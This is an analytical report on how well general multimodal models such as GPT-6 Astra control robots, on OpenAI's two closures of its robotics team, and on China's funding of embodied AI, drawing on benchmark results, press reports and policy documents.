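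Demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues added one demonstration of the same task from another scene, Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was given as pictures and to 12.9% when it was given as a written description. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on five tasks from another benchmark. Showing it only the first and last pictures of a demonstration reduced its success rate from 64% to 46%, but combining pictures with written steps and the recorded movements raised it to 86%.

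A task with mahjong tiles shows why one demonstration may not be enough. The robot has to pick the tile that matches an opponent's play, flip it and add it to a row. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra chose the right tile but never completed the task, while the best specialised policy completed it 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that one arm could not both flip the tile and place it. After seeing a demonstration, Astra copied passing the tile to the other arm, but knocked over the row with the final push.

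### Pairing Astra with a faster policy

Many robot systems already combine a slow model that plans with a fast one that moves, as Gemini Robotics does. The SenseNova team tested several ways of doing this with Astra and a version of π0.5 that had trained on RoboDojo:

| Set-up | Success | Tokens used by Astra (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
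| Astra checks every movement that π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, with demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Having Astra set goals for π0.5 did not help at all. This division of labour is close to SayCan's, and it fails if the lower model can't carry out the goals it is given. Performance improved when π0.5 suggested movements and Astra could accept, change or reject them before the arm moved. π0.5 has learned from demonstrations how to approach and grip things, while Astra is better at recognising when a suggestion doesn't fit the task.

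Checking four movements at once used fewer tokens than checking each one separately and worked at least as well. The best combination used more than seven times as many tokens as Astra alone.

The experiment shows that the two models' abilities are complementary, but not that they can work together at the speed of a real robot, because the simulator paused while Astra computed each decision. A real robot would need the fast policy to keep acting safely between Astra's decisions. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, said that Astra was also too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably need a small model of its own in case its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it quite possible that one large model would eventually do both jobs.

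### What happened on real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a complete success, a record that a factory would be very unlikely to accept. They had not chosen these trials to be representative, so one in 33 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's success rate.

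The SenseNova team had more success with eight robots, ranging from a single arm to a humanoid. They gave Astra no demonstrations, but people wrote instructions about each robot and sometimes about where to grip. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. On one arm, it folded cloth in two of four attempts. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three robots. In real-world tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra succeeded 40% of the time overall and did well mainly at basic picking and placing.

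Astra's use of the cameras was impressive. When one arm held a flower over a vase with the stem pointing straight down, the camera on that wrist could not show the vase's mouth. Astra moved the other arm until its camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower. People who steer robots for demonstrations can usually see the scene directly, so their recordings contain few examples of moving an arm to get a better view.

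Trying again is less useful on a real robot, because objects fall on the floor and motors overheat. A finger joint on one robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated attempts to grasp something, and the trial had to pause. Astra had no feedback about the load on the fingers, so it could not detect the strain. Touch sensors might help. In simulated tasks that depend on touch, Zhou and colleagues raised Astra's success rate from 14% to 50% by giving it the measured forces as text. Pictures from the same sensors raised it only to 30%.

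Delay is a more serious problem. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing per attempt in the SenseNova team's tests. With ten times the steps, an attempt took more than three hours on average. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of the time computing, and one attempt to handle an object took over an hour. The team roughly estimates that a million tokens cost a dollar, and even easy simulated tasks used about a million.

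The team also built a simulated flat where time does not stop while the model thinks. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once a frying egg had set, but took about 90 seconds to do so, by which time the egg had charred. In another trial it kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams. That seems right for most paid work, although Astra may already be able to sort rigid objects slowly.

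### Newer models in November

More than one model now has this ability. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in late November, tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice attempts per task, then attempted ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7.

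GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Much as in RoboDojo, the models did well where they could calculate the movement and poorly where objects were awkward to hold. Because the robot, the tasks and the practice all differ, we can't use the scores to measure how much the models had improved since September.

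### Why is Astra so much better than GPT-5.5?

One explanation is that training on language transfers to action. To place a block behind a bowl, a robot's policy has to interpret "behind" correctly, and specialised policies often don't. Pikus and colleagues found that MolmoAct2, a VLA, put a Rubik's cube into a bowl three times out of three but failed every time they asked it to put the cube behind the bowl. Text also seems to help Astra with the movement itself. Zhou and colleagues found that written steps raised its success rate from 64% to 78%, while a series of pictures made no difference.

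These results show that Astra can use language well while it controls a robot, but not that it learned to control robots from language. GPT-5.5 was presumably also trained on an enormous amount of text, and it almost always failed. Qwen's plans were nearly always right, but its movements were mostly wrong. So if a model can learn to control movement from text, that takes much more text, or a much larger model, than learning what a task means.

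The gap in success rates between GPT-5.5 and Astra may exaggerate the difference in their abilities, however. If a task needs 20 correct movements in a row, a robot with a 79% chance of getting each one right finishes 0.9% of its attempts, while a robot with a 93% chance finishes 23%. A moderate improvement in each movement could therefore produce a 25-fold difference in success, without any new kind of ability. LeCun applied the same arithmetic to tokens, and in both cases it ignores recovery from mistakes.

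A second explanation is that Astra's ability to control robots came mostly from training on images, code and computer use. To click a button, a model must find a point in an image and output its coordinates, which is a lot like choosing a target for a gripper. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in related skills. Astra scored 92.7% on a test of finding items on a screen, up from 76.9%, and 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3%. Astra's use of code to calculate the position of a test tube also fits this explanation.

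I find this more convincing than transfer from language alone, but the only evidence is that several abilities improved together. OpenAI changed many things between the two models and has not said which mattered. Undisclosed robot data could also have contributed, though other companies' results make it less likely that such data explains everything. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Astra in Ge and colleagues' small test and completed 61.2% of the RoboLab tasks.

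The third explanation is that the harness and the extra time produced Astra's results. They clearly account for much of the variation among those results. Astra went from 37% to 97% on the same real tasks when the harness changed, and most of its 81.9% on RoboDojo depended on extra steps. But in the first test GPT-5.5 had the same harness and the same number of turns, so neither can explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.5. A good harness seems to let a model use its existing ability to judge distances and correct its mistakes, and a harness with ready-made movements can replace some of those skills.

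### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A laboratory could start with one model pretrained only on text, from which it had removed robot recordings as far as possible. It would make four copies and spend the same amount on training each of them further:

- one on more text
- one on images and video
- one on code and computer use
- one on a mixture of all of these

The copies that never learned from images couldn't use a camera, so one version of the test would give every copy the positions and shapes of objects as numbers. A second version would give camera images to the copies that could use them. The researchers would run each copy in a simple harness like Zhang and colleagues' and in a better one like Wang and colleagues', both with the normal number of steps and with ten times as many. The tasks would have to be new, so that no copy could have read about them.

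If language transfers to action, the copy trained on more text should do nearly as well as the others when all of them receive numbers. If images or computer use matter more, the copies with that training should do best even in the simple harness. If the harness and time matter most, all four copies should improve greatly with better software and more steps, and end with similar results.

Training four large models for this would be expensive, and only a few companies could do it at Astra's scale. Researchers could do a smaller version with an open model such as Qwen. Pikus and colleagues have already done part of it by keeping the harness fixed and changing only the training. They could replace the 40 simulated robot tasks with the same amount of practice at using a computer to see whether Qwen's movements still improve.

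## OpenAI closes its robotics team twice

OpenAI worked on robots before it worked on large language models. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that a 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework. The company has since closed its robotics team twice, in 2020 and in November 2026, and gave nearly opposite explanations for the two decisions.

### A hand that practised in simulation

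The first team's best-known project was Dactyl, a system that controlled a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 Dactyl could turn a block to show a chosen face. In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of it solving a Rubik's Cube with one hand. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and Dactyl had to make the turns without dropping the cube.

Dactyl learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it built up the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. To help the skill carry over to a real hand despite the simulator's errors, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation:

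1. The simulator starts with a single value for each physical property, such as the friction of the fingers or the weight of the cube.
2. From time to time, the software sets one property to the edge of its current range and measures how well the network copes.
3. If the network does well, the software widens the range. If it does badly, the software narrows it.
4. The network keeps practising on random values from all the ranges, which grow as it improves.

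In a made-up example, friction might start at 1, then vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and eventually between 0.5 and 2. A network that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on a real hand, even if nobody knows that hand's exact friction. Dactyl's network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand during an attempt. It kept working when the researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe.

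VentureBeat put Dactyl's success rate at about 20% to 60%. In OpenAI's 2019 results, the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns and 20% of the time in the most difficult case, which took 26. If each turn had the same chance of success, that chance would be between 94% and 97%. These numbers are rough because OpenAI had run only ten trials of its best version.

OpenAI's system also took a lot of practice to learn one skill. The roboticist Oliver Brock responded to news of the closure by posting videos of a robot hand that did similar manipulation without any learning. OpenAI hoped its method would extend to many other skills, which a hand-designed controller would not.

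### Why Zaremba closed the team

OpenAI didn't announce the closure. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who ran the robotics team, revealed it on the podcast Gradient Dissent when the host asked why he had chosen to work on robots (transcript in *What could make AI conscious?*). *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the news that July. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had made the decision in October 2020, five months after it published GPT-3.

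Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. He said OpenAI's methods worked extremely well in fields with plenty of data, and robotics was not one of them. Dactyl had 13,000 years of experience, over 200 times as much as Generalist later recorded for GEN-1, but nearly all of Dactyl's experience came from one simulated hand holding one object. Zaremba wanted data like the text of the web, from which a model could learn a great deal before it practised any particular task.

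He also thought the team's approach lacked some components of AGI. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data its robots generated. By 2021 he believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow it. OpenAI also told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it later used to train ChatGPT, was producing faster progress than robotics.

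Zaremba still believed in the team's work, and said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. His reason for closing the team was therefore that robots were a slow way to reach AGI, not that he thought they would never work.

VentureBeat also suspected commercial motives. Robots are expensive, OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft, and more than 300 apps were already using GPT-3. Neither Zaremba nor OpenAI gave cost as a reason, though "cheaper IQ points" is partly an argument about cost.

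Zaremba said robotics could revive if someone found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if researchers built video models as powerful as the text models of the time. He warned that video needed far more computing power than text, and that the resulting models might be too large to control a robot in real time. OpenAI later tried both approaches.

### The return to robotics

At first OpenAI relied on other companies' robots. It led a funding round for the Norwegian company 1X in 2023. In February 2024 it invested in Figure, a Californian start-up, and agreed to develop models for Figure's humanoids. In a demonstration a few weeks later, a Figure robot talked to a person, handed over an apple and put away dishes. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI is re-building its robotics team to create the brains for robots* described a plan to supply models to robot makers, not build robots itself.

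Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 and switched to its own model, Helix. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot's AI and hardware have to come from the same company. 宋 suggests this might be true because the company that runs the robots learns how they move and where they fail, and it can improve a model faster if it doesn't have to pass all this on to a partner.

OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because it began building its own source of robot data the same month. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队* (2026) summarises what Business Insider found at OpenAI's laboratory in San Francisco in January 2026. About 100 people worked there in three shifts, using 3D-printed controllers to steer robot arms. They started by putting rubber ducks in cups and moved on to folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. OpenAI was planning another laboratory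 in Richmond, California.

The company was also preparing to make hardware. In January 2026 it invited American manufacturers to offer parts such as motors and gearboxes, aiming to choose suppliers in 2027. By 19 September its website listed 27 jobs related to robotics, up from 11 in May, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). They included a gear designer, a supply-chain manager and a lawyer who would work only on robots, and one listing described OpenAI as "a growing hardware company."

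In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company was building a humanoid robot. According to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026), he said the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body. Altman hoped to show the robot to the public in 2027.

### When did the new team begin?

Reports disagree about when OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the Fortune article that broke the news of the second closure, reports that OpenAI rebuilt a stand-alone team in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the start of the rebuilding to January 2025. 宋 describes a team that had existed for 166 days.

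These dates refer to different events. In 2024 OpenAI began hiring again to supply models to Figure and others. In January 2025 it started on its own hardware, advertising for people who could design sensors and build prototypes. The 166 days run from 31 May 2026, when Altman announced that "OpenAI Robotics" was hiring, to Fortune's report on 13 November. He said then that the team had grown over the previous year out of research on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh. So on 31 May OpenAI introduced an existing team to the public, and the data laboratory had already been running for more than a year.

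Dissolving the team was a real change of plan, because OpenAI had spent about two years on it and paid for round-the-clock data collection. Closing the team after five months would have been less significant, since the company might never have been serious about the idea.

### What OpenAI changed in November 2026

The robotics researchers joined OpenAI's main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The hardware and applied robotics staff went to the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved that week at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin, though Shao found it empty.

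OpenAI told Fortune that it wanted to speed up its robotics work, not abandon it. At the start of 2026, its researchers had assumed that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, its video generator, which had learned something about how objects move. According to 宋, the plan was to train a robot policy from what the video model had learned. Then GPT-6 Astra and other general models proved able to control robots directly, which made the video step look unnecessary.

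Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI probably now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, a robot is one more application of a general model, like a programming agent or a tool for lawyers.

Both times, OpenAI wanted its researchers on whatever would reach AGI soonest. In 2020 it dropped robotics because the work was too far from the main path to AGI. A robotics group then gained little from sharing a model with the language researchers, since GPT-3 could not have helped Dactyl turn a cube. By 2026 general models could do more for robots, and OpenAI absorbed robotics because the main path seemed to lead there anyway.

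The bet also looked better in November than it had in September. Anthropic reported on 9 November that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 in the same harness. If general models keep improving this quickly, one may outperform a separate robot model that a team has spent two years building.

### Sora and the pressure on costs

Another possible explanation is money. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while trying to raise more money and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests". In May the Wall Street Journal reported that he had considered turning robotics and consumer devices into separate companies that could raise their own money. He decided against it, partly because OpenAI might still have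 had to include their losses in its accounts.

OpenAI had already shut down the Sora app in March 2026, when it was losing an estimated $1 million a day in computing costs, according to *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI*. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, people close to the company said that before the shutdown, researchers who did not work on language models often had requests for computing power refused or got too little to test their ideas, and that the Sora team felt neglected. Chen replied that combining long-term research with products people use makes OpenAI's science stronger.

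The order of events somewhat supports OpenAI's technical explanation. If cost had been the only reason, March would have been a good time to end robotics as well. Instead, Ramesh's group took in the Sora team, and OpenAI more than doubled its robotics job listings over the summer. OpenAI changed its plan only after Astra came out in September.

But the timing doesn't rule out cost as the reason. The listings reached 27 more than two weeks after Astra's release, when OpenAI must have known a lot about what the model could do. Between then and November, outside researchers published their robot tests and OpenAI moved closer to going public, so either could have prompted the decision. The two explanations also overlap, because a general model that can control a robot makes a separate robot model harder to justify to investors.

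The move's effect on the researchers is hard to predict. In Chen's group, they may get access to far more computing power than a side project would, but they will have to compete for it with people whose work on language models brings in revenue.

### Can a general model do without factory data?

Some roboticists doubt that general models will be enough. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) paraphrases Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, as arguing that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. For example, a robot that pushes a connector into a car door has to adjust for the connector's stiffness and how far the door has shifted on the line. Nobody has written these details down, and a video from another factory won't show them.

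NVIDIA's results with GR00T 2 suggest that a robot needs local data but may not need much of it. The model reached 95% on 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, but only 40% without any. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record. A company that can adapt its model this quickly does not need years of experience in a factory to compete there.

Tedrake's point is harder to answer for jobs that depend on precise contact. In the real-robot tests described earlier, Astra failed every time it tried to insert a plug. NVIDIA's robot inserted cables in 94% of attempts and chargers in 96%, but NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning on the physical robot. Even at those rates, a company will probably find the rarer faults only by running robots on a production line for a long time, and OpenAI has no fleet of robots doing that.

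OpenAI could leave this part to its customers. 凤凰网科技 points out that a robot maker can use an outside model for understanding and planning, and train the movements on its own data. OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Figure, but Figure ended it because it wanted to control both. A much better general model might make robot makers more willing to depend on OpenAI, but getting information about failures from one company to another would still be a problem.

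O’Shei also objects that a factory can't rely on a model in a distant data centre, because of delays and the risk of losing the connection. In NVIDIA's Astranomy study, Astra took nearly 19 seconds to make each decision when it controlled the simulated arm directly, which is the real-time problem that Zaremba raised in 2021. Its more successful set-up used an estimated $36.40 of computing for every task it completed. People in the Chinese robotics industry also told 宋 that GPT models help with robotics but are still far from replacing models trained for it.

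### How to tell absorption from retreat

OpenAI has not disclosed how much money, staff or computing power robotics will now get, or whether the data laboratory and the humanoid prototype will continue. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 jobs were open, out of more than 800 across the company (钟, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*). 虎嗅网 found 27 in September, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job.

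The best evidence of absorption would be robot data in the training of OpenAI's general models. OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data unticked in its public summary of Astra's training content. If it ticks that box for a later model and mentions robot movements, the people who moved to Chen's group have probably changed what the main models learn. Regular robot results in OpenAI's model announcements would also be evidence, especially on tasks such as inserting a plug, where general models are weak and unlikely to improve just by getting better at programming.

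Signs of retreat would include closing the San Francisco laboratory, cancelling the one in Richmond, or letting 2027 pass without choosing suppliers. Another would be robotics researchers leaving for companies like Physical Intelligence, as several of the RT-2 team did. Good results from outsiders who connect OpenAI's models to their own robots would not show whether OpenAI is still committed to robotics. Outsiders were getting such results before the reorganisation, and could keep getting them if OpenAI stopped all its robotics work.

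The control system of the humanoid that Altman has promised for 2027 will show whether robotics has joined OpenAI's main research path. It has if the robot runs on the same model that OpenAI sells for writing and programming, with only simple software between the model and the motors. If the robot instead needs a small, fast policy trained on the laboratory's recordings, OpenAI will have merged its teams but kept a separate research path for movement, much as Google DeepMind has.

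## China funds several routes at once

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that China invests in "not one but multiple paths to AGI": large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI. A national government can support different routes in different organisations, so that no single company can end one of them, whereas OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and reassigned its people when its leaders decided that general models could control robots. CSET has good evidence that China backs embodied AI, but many of China's embodied projects also depend on language models.

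### What the policy documents name

Brain-inspired AI copies features of real brains, such as neurons that send brief pulses. According to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the 2017 national AI plan already presented it as a path to general AI. Embodied AI entered official policy later. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) begins its timeline in May 2023, when Beijing's city government listed general agents, embodied intelligence and brain-like intelligence under the heading "exploring new paths". Premier Li Qiang first included embodied AI in the government's annual work report in March 2025.

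Some of these documents link robots to AGI explicitly. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a scale for grading embodied systems whose top level, G5, is AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai published a list of AGI projects, and the first item was computing infrastructure for training embodied AI.

The national plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, partly supports CSET's account. Its section on future industries lists embodied AI with quantum technology, hydrogen, fusion and 6G as a new source of economic growth, and directs officials to explore diverse technical routes in these industries. Its section on algorithms encourages work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarms, and exploration of the path or paths to AGI (the Chinese wording could mean either). Neither section lists brain-inspired AI, though the first includes brain-computer interfaces.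 The clearest official support for brain-inspired AI as a path to AGI is therefore several years old.

A list of technologies also doesn't show how much money each one gets, and neither does CSET's count of research papers. Tsinghua University had the most papers on embodied AI, with 43 between January 2022 and September 2025. That is less than one a month, so the search probably missed much of the field.

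*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many senior Chinese scientists think it unwise to rely on large generative models alone. In an interview summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argued that China should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that need little data.

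But several of the scientists whom CSET quotes in favour of embodied AI want to build it on language models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, for example, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, call embodied AI one of the key paths to AI's goals and say that large language and multimodal models have sped up its development. In November 2023, the industry ministry likewise said that the first technology to develop for humanoids was a "brain" based on large AI models. Chinese robot policy has therefore been based for years on the assumption that the two routes would combine.

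### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that opened in 2018 with support from the city and the national science ministry. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, names three paths to AGI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models, and brain emulation. BAAI has worked on all three. It built the Wu Dao language models and trains robot models called RoboBrain, and in December 2024 its researchers published a simulation of a small worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. Founders of the language-model companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI did research there, as did Wang He, who later founded the robot company Galbot.

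BAAI's current director, Wang Zhongyuan, thinks the next step is a world model. In June 2026 he told reporters that researchers were building four different kinds, and explained what he thought each one lacked (邱 (2026), in *专访智源研究院院长王仲远：VLA不会死，但世界模型是未来*, printed the interview):

| Centred on | Examples | Wang Zhongyuan's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Gemini 3, VLAs | Learns the world as people describe it, not the physical consequences |
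| Pixels | Sora, Seedance | Can produce convincing video of impossible events, such as flying pigs |
| Three-dimensional structure | World Labs' Marble | The shape of a scene is not its physical state |
| Visual representations | LeCun's JEPA models | A change in the representation is not the same as a change in the world |

His objection to language-centred models is overstated when applied to VLAs, which also train on recordings of robots moving real objects. It has looked even weaker since September, when GPT-6 Astra, which would belong in the same row, proved able to control robot arms.

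BAAI is trying to merge the language-centred approach with the one based on visual representations. Its design compresses everything the system receives, such as video and spoken instructions, into one shared representation. The model learns to predict the next physical state instead of the next word. Separate networks, called decoders, then turn the representation into whatever the task requires. If a cup is about to fall, one decoder could draw the next scene, another could produce the robot's movement, and a third could work out where the cup is and how much force to use.

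Wang Zhongyuan agrees with LeCun that language models have serious limits, but says that giving up language would mean giving up the physical knowledge people have written down. A drawback of merging the two approaches is that a shared representation may have to keep information a robot doesn't need. JEPA models can ignore unpredictable details, but a decoder that draws the next scene needs some of them.

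He also sets a demanding standard for world models. A model should obey physical laws and connect actions with their results, so that it predicts a different outcome when an open bottle falls than when a closed one does. It should keep track of time. If the camera turns away from a bottle being filled next to a clock and then turns back, the bottle's contents and the clock should both have changed by the right amount. The model should also be useful for many tasks. He thinks the most direct test is to put it on a robot and see whether the robot completes tasks outside the model's training data.

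He compares the field to deep learning in about 2012 and expects robots to need three years or more to get such a brain. Until then, he sees VLAs as useful for particular jobs like sorting parcels. In 2024, BAAI predicted that AI would move from language models to models trained on several kinds of data from the start, and from there into the physical world. These are successive stages more than competing approaches, so BAAI's programme is less varied than Huang's three paths suggest.

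### How large the embodied sector is

China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90% of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from the German research institute MERICS (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026). The industry is still small compared with that for ordinary industrial robots, of which Chinese factories installed 295,000 in 2024. The industry ministry counted more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 products in 2025, according to the national statistics bureau's newspaper (王 and 张, 2026).

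The wider field includes companies that make robot models, parts and data. Zhou Zhifeng, a managing partner at the investment firm Qiming Venture Partners, said in July 2026 that more than 370 embodied AI companies had started in China in two years. He valued ten of them at about 20 billion yuan each and another twenty at about 10 billion each, according to *抢滩世界模型，具身智能的下一场淘汰赛* (宁 and 杨, 2026). Together, those thirty would be worth about 400 billion yuan, or roughly $55 billion.

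These valuations depend on robots becoming much more useful. The founder of UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Chang and colleagues put the average price at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cite an estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000. That price is based on the robot saving 80,000 yuan a year in wages and paying for itself in two years. If it does half a worker's job, it saves 40,000 a year, so the price has to fall to 80,000 unless the robot works two shifts.

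Governments provide some of the money. A national venture fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan, about €120 billion, to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. But a representative of the state planning agency has warned publicly that too many humanoid companies could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research.

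### What changed after Astra

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, shortened his forecast for embodied AI's "ChatGPT moment" within two months. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% in their trading debut, he said it might come in two or three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest. In mid-October, after Astra's release, he said it might take only a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). He added that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might solve the field's problems completely, and that his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough".

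Wang Xingxing uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point when robots can follow instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. A robot that met this standard but failed every task in the remaining places would fail 36% of the time overall. Meeting the standard would be a major research advance, but few people would buy a household robot that unreliable.

In his company's own test, the model got a robot to find colours on a palette, change paints and clean the brush without any extra training. He still thinks companies need data from real robots to get a hand through the last few centimetres of a task (胡, 2026, *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*). On 22 October he said that the main difficulty was matching a model's inputs and outputs to a real robot, and that robots would spread faster in commercial services than in homes or factories (界面, 2026, *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头*).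 A good brain from another company could help Unitree sell more of the robot bodies it is best known for, but it would be more of a threat to companies whose main product is the brain.

Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the world-model company GigaAI, warned in September that language-model companies might well swallow firms like his within one or two years, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). But Zhu Xing, the chief executive of Ant Group's robotics company, called Astra a research tool and said that knowing how to collect and process data was a more basic advantage. Chen Boyuan, who founded another start-up, found that GPT-6 took 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup, and concluded that robots need their own base model.

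Investors began asking whether a general model would replace a company's product. Until then, valuations had rested on the belief that general models would struggle to take over robotics. Funding for embodied AI fell in September, but Astra was probably only part of the reason. Investors were already more cautious because regulators had tightened their review of humanoid companies' share listings and sales had not kept up with valuations. One month of figures isn't enough to separate these causes.

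Language-model companies also moved further into robotics. ByteDance's Seed team, which develops its models, advertised dozens of robotics jobs, and DeepSeek reportedly led an investment in Winverse AI, a start-up founded by former Tencent scientist Han Hu. Alibaba had already set up a robotics group within its Qwen team in October 2025, before Astra. Astra gave these companies a stronger reason to continue, and they have far more money and computing power than most robot start-ups.

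### A spread of bets or a policy for making robots?

China has good reasons to support robotics apart from AGI. Its workforce is shrinking, and its electric-car industry already makes batteries, sensors and motors that robots can use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists a lead in the race to AGI as one possible gain from robotics, alongside faster growth, help with an ageing population and military power. Hannas and colleagues, who make the strongest case that China sees embodied AI as a path to AGI, concede that much of the research may only produce better robots.

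Brain-inspired AI is a better test of whether China deliberately funds several routes to AGI, because it has fewer obvious products. The 2017 plan and Beijing's 2023 measures suggest that officials wanted an alternative to large models. Support for embodied AI probably reflects both that aim and industrial policy, but industrial policy explains more of its scale. This also makes the support more durable, because China would still want factories full of robots if language models reached AGI first.

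The central government didn't choose all the projects, either. After Li Qiang's report in March 2025, about ten provinces and cities reportedly included embodied AI or intelligent robots in their own annual reports. Local governments that copy a national priority can create many companies without adding a new approach.

### Different companies, similar base models

The 370 new companies differ more in their robots and customers than in their models. Chang and colleagues found that Chinese developers still look to American research for designs such as the VLA, and that most of the major ones use NVIDIA's chips or software. Many also start from similar trained models. AgiBot built its GO-1 robot model on InternVL, a vision-language model from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, and BAAI built RoboBrain 2.0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

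Companies that share a base model can still learn different things from their own robots, but they start with the same weaknesses. If the model estimates distances poorly, each company has to correct the problem with its own data. China's robotics industry relies on fewer base models than the number of companies suggests.

Chinese developers still differ in their approaches. The Chengdu Humanoid Robot Innovation Center runs its robot on several small models for perception and movement instead of one large vision-language-action (VLA) model. The start-up Shengshu began with a video generator and is extending it to robot control. Daxiao Robotics combines vision, language, force and movement in one representation, much as BAAI does, and wants its system to run on the robot itself.

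Astra makes such approaches harder to finance. If investors fear that a general model will replace a start-up, the start-up can reassure them by building on the best general model available. But if most start-ups do this, China's many robot companies will follow only a few routes. Public money could support the companies that choose a different one. The 2026–2030 plan promises new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus" research, and more freedom for scientists to decide on their technical route. These promises cover all of science, so their effect on AI will depend on whether funding bodies support teams that don't start from a language model.

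## Why research groups converge or diverge

China has hundreds of robot start-ups, but many of them build on the same few base models. Google DeepMind is a single organisation, yet it trains separate models for proteins, robots and virtual worlds. Counting organisations is therefore a poor way to count research paths. It is more useful to compare what each group shared with others, what it kept separate, and the reason it gave:

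| Case | Shared | Separate | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's robots, 1980s | The goal of machine intelligence | Design with no central model | An office changes too often to model in full |
| OpenAI closes robotics, 2020 | Nothing, since the work ended | Nothing | Too little robot data |
| Anthropic, from 2021 | One team and one line of models | No games or robotics group | Language models improve predictably with scale |
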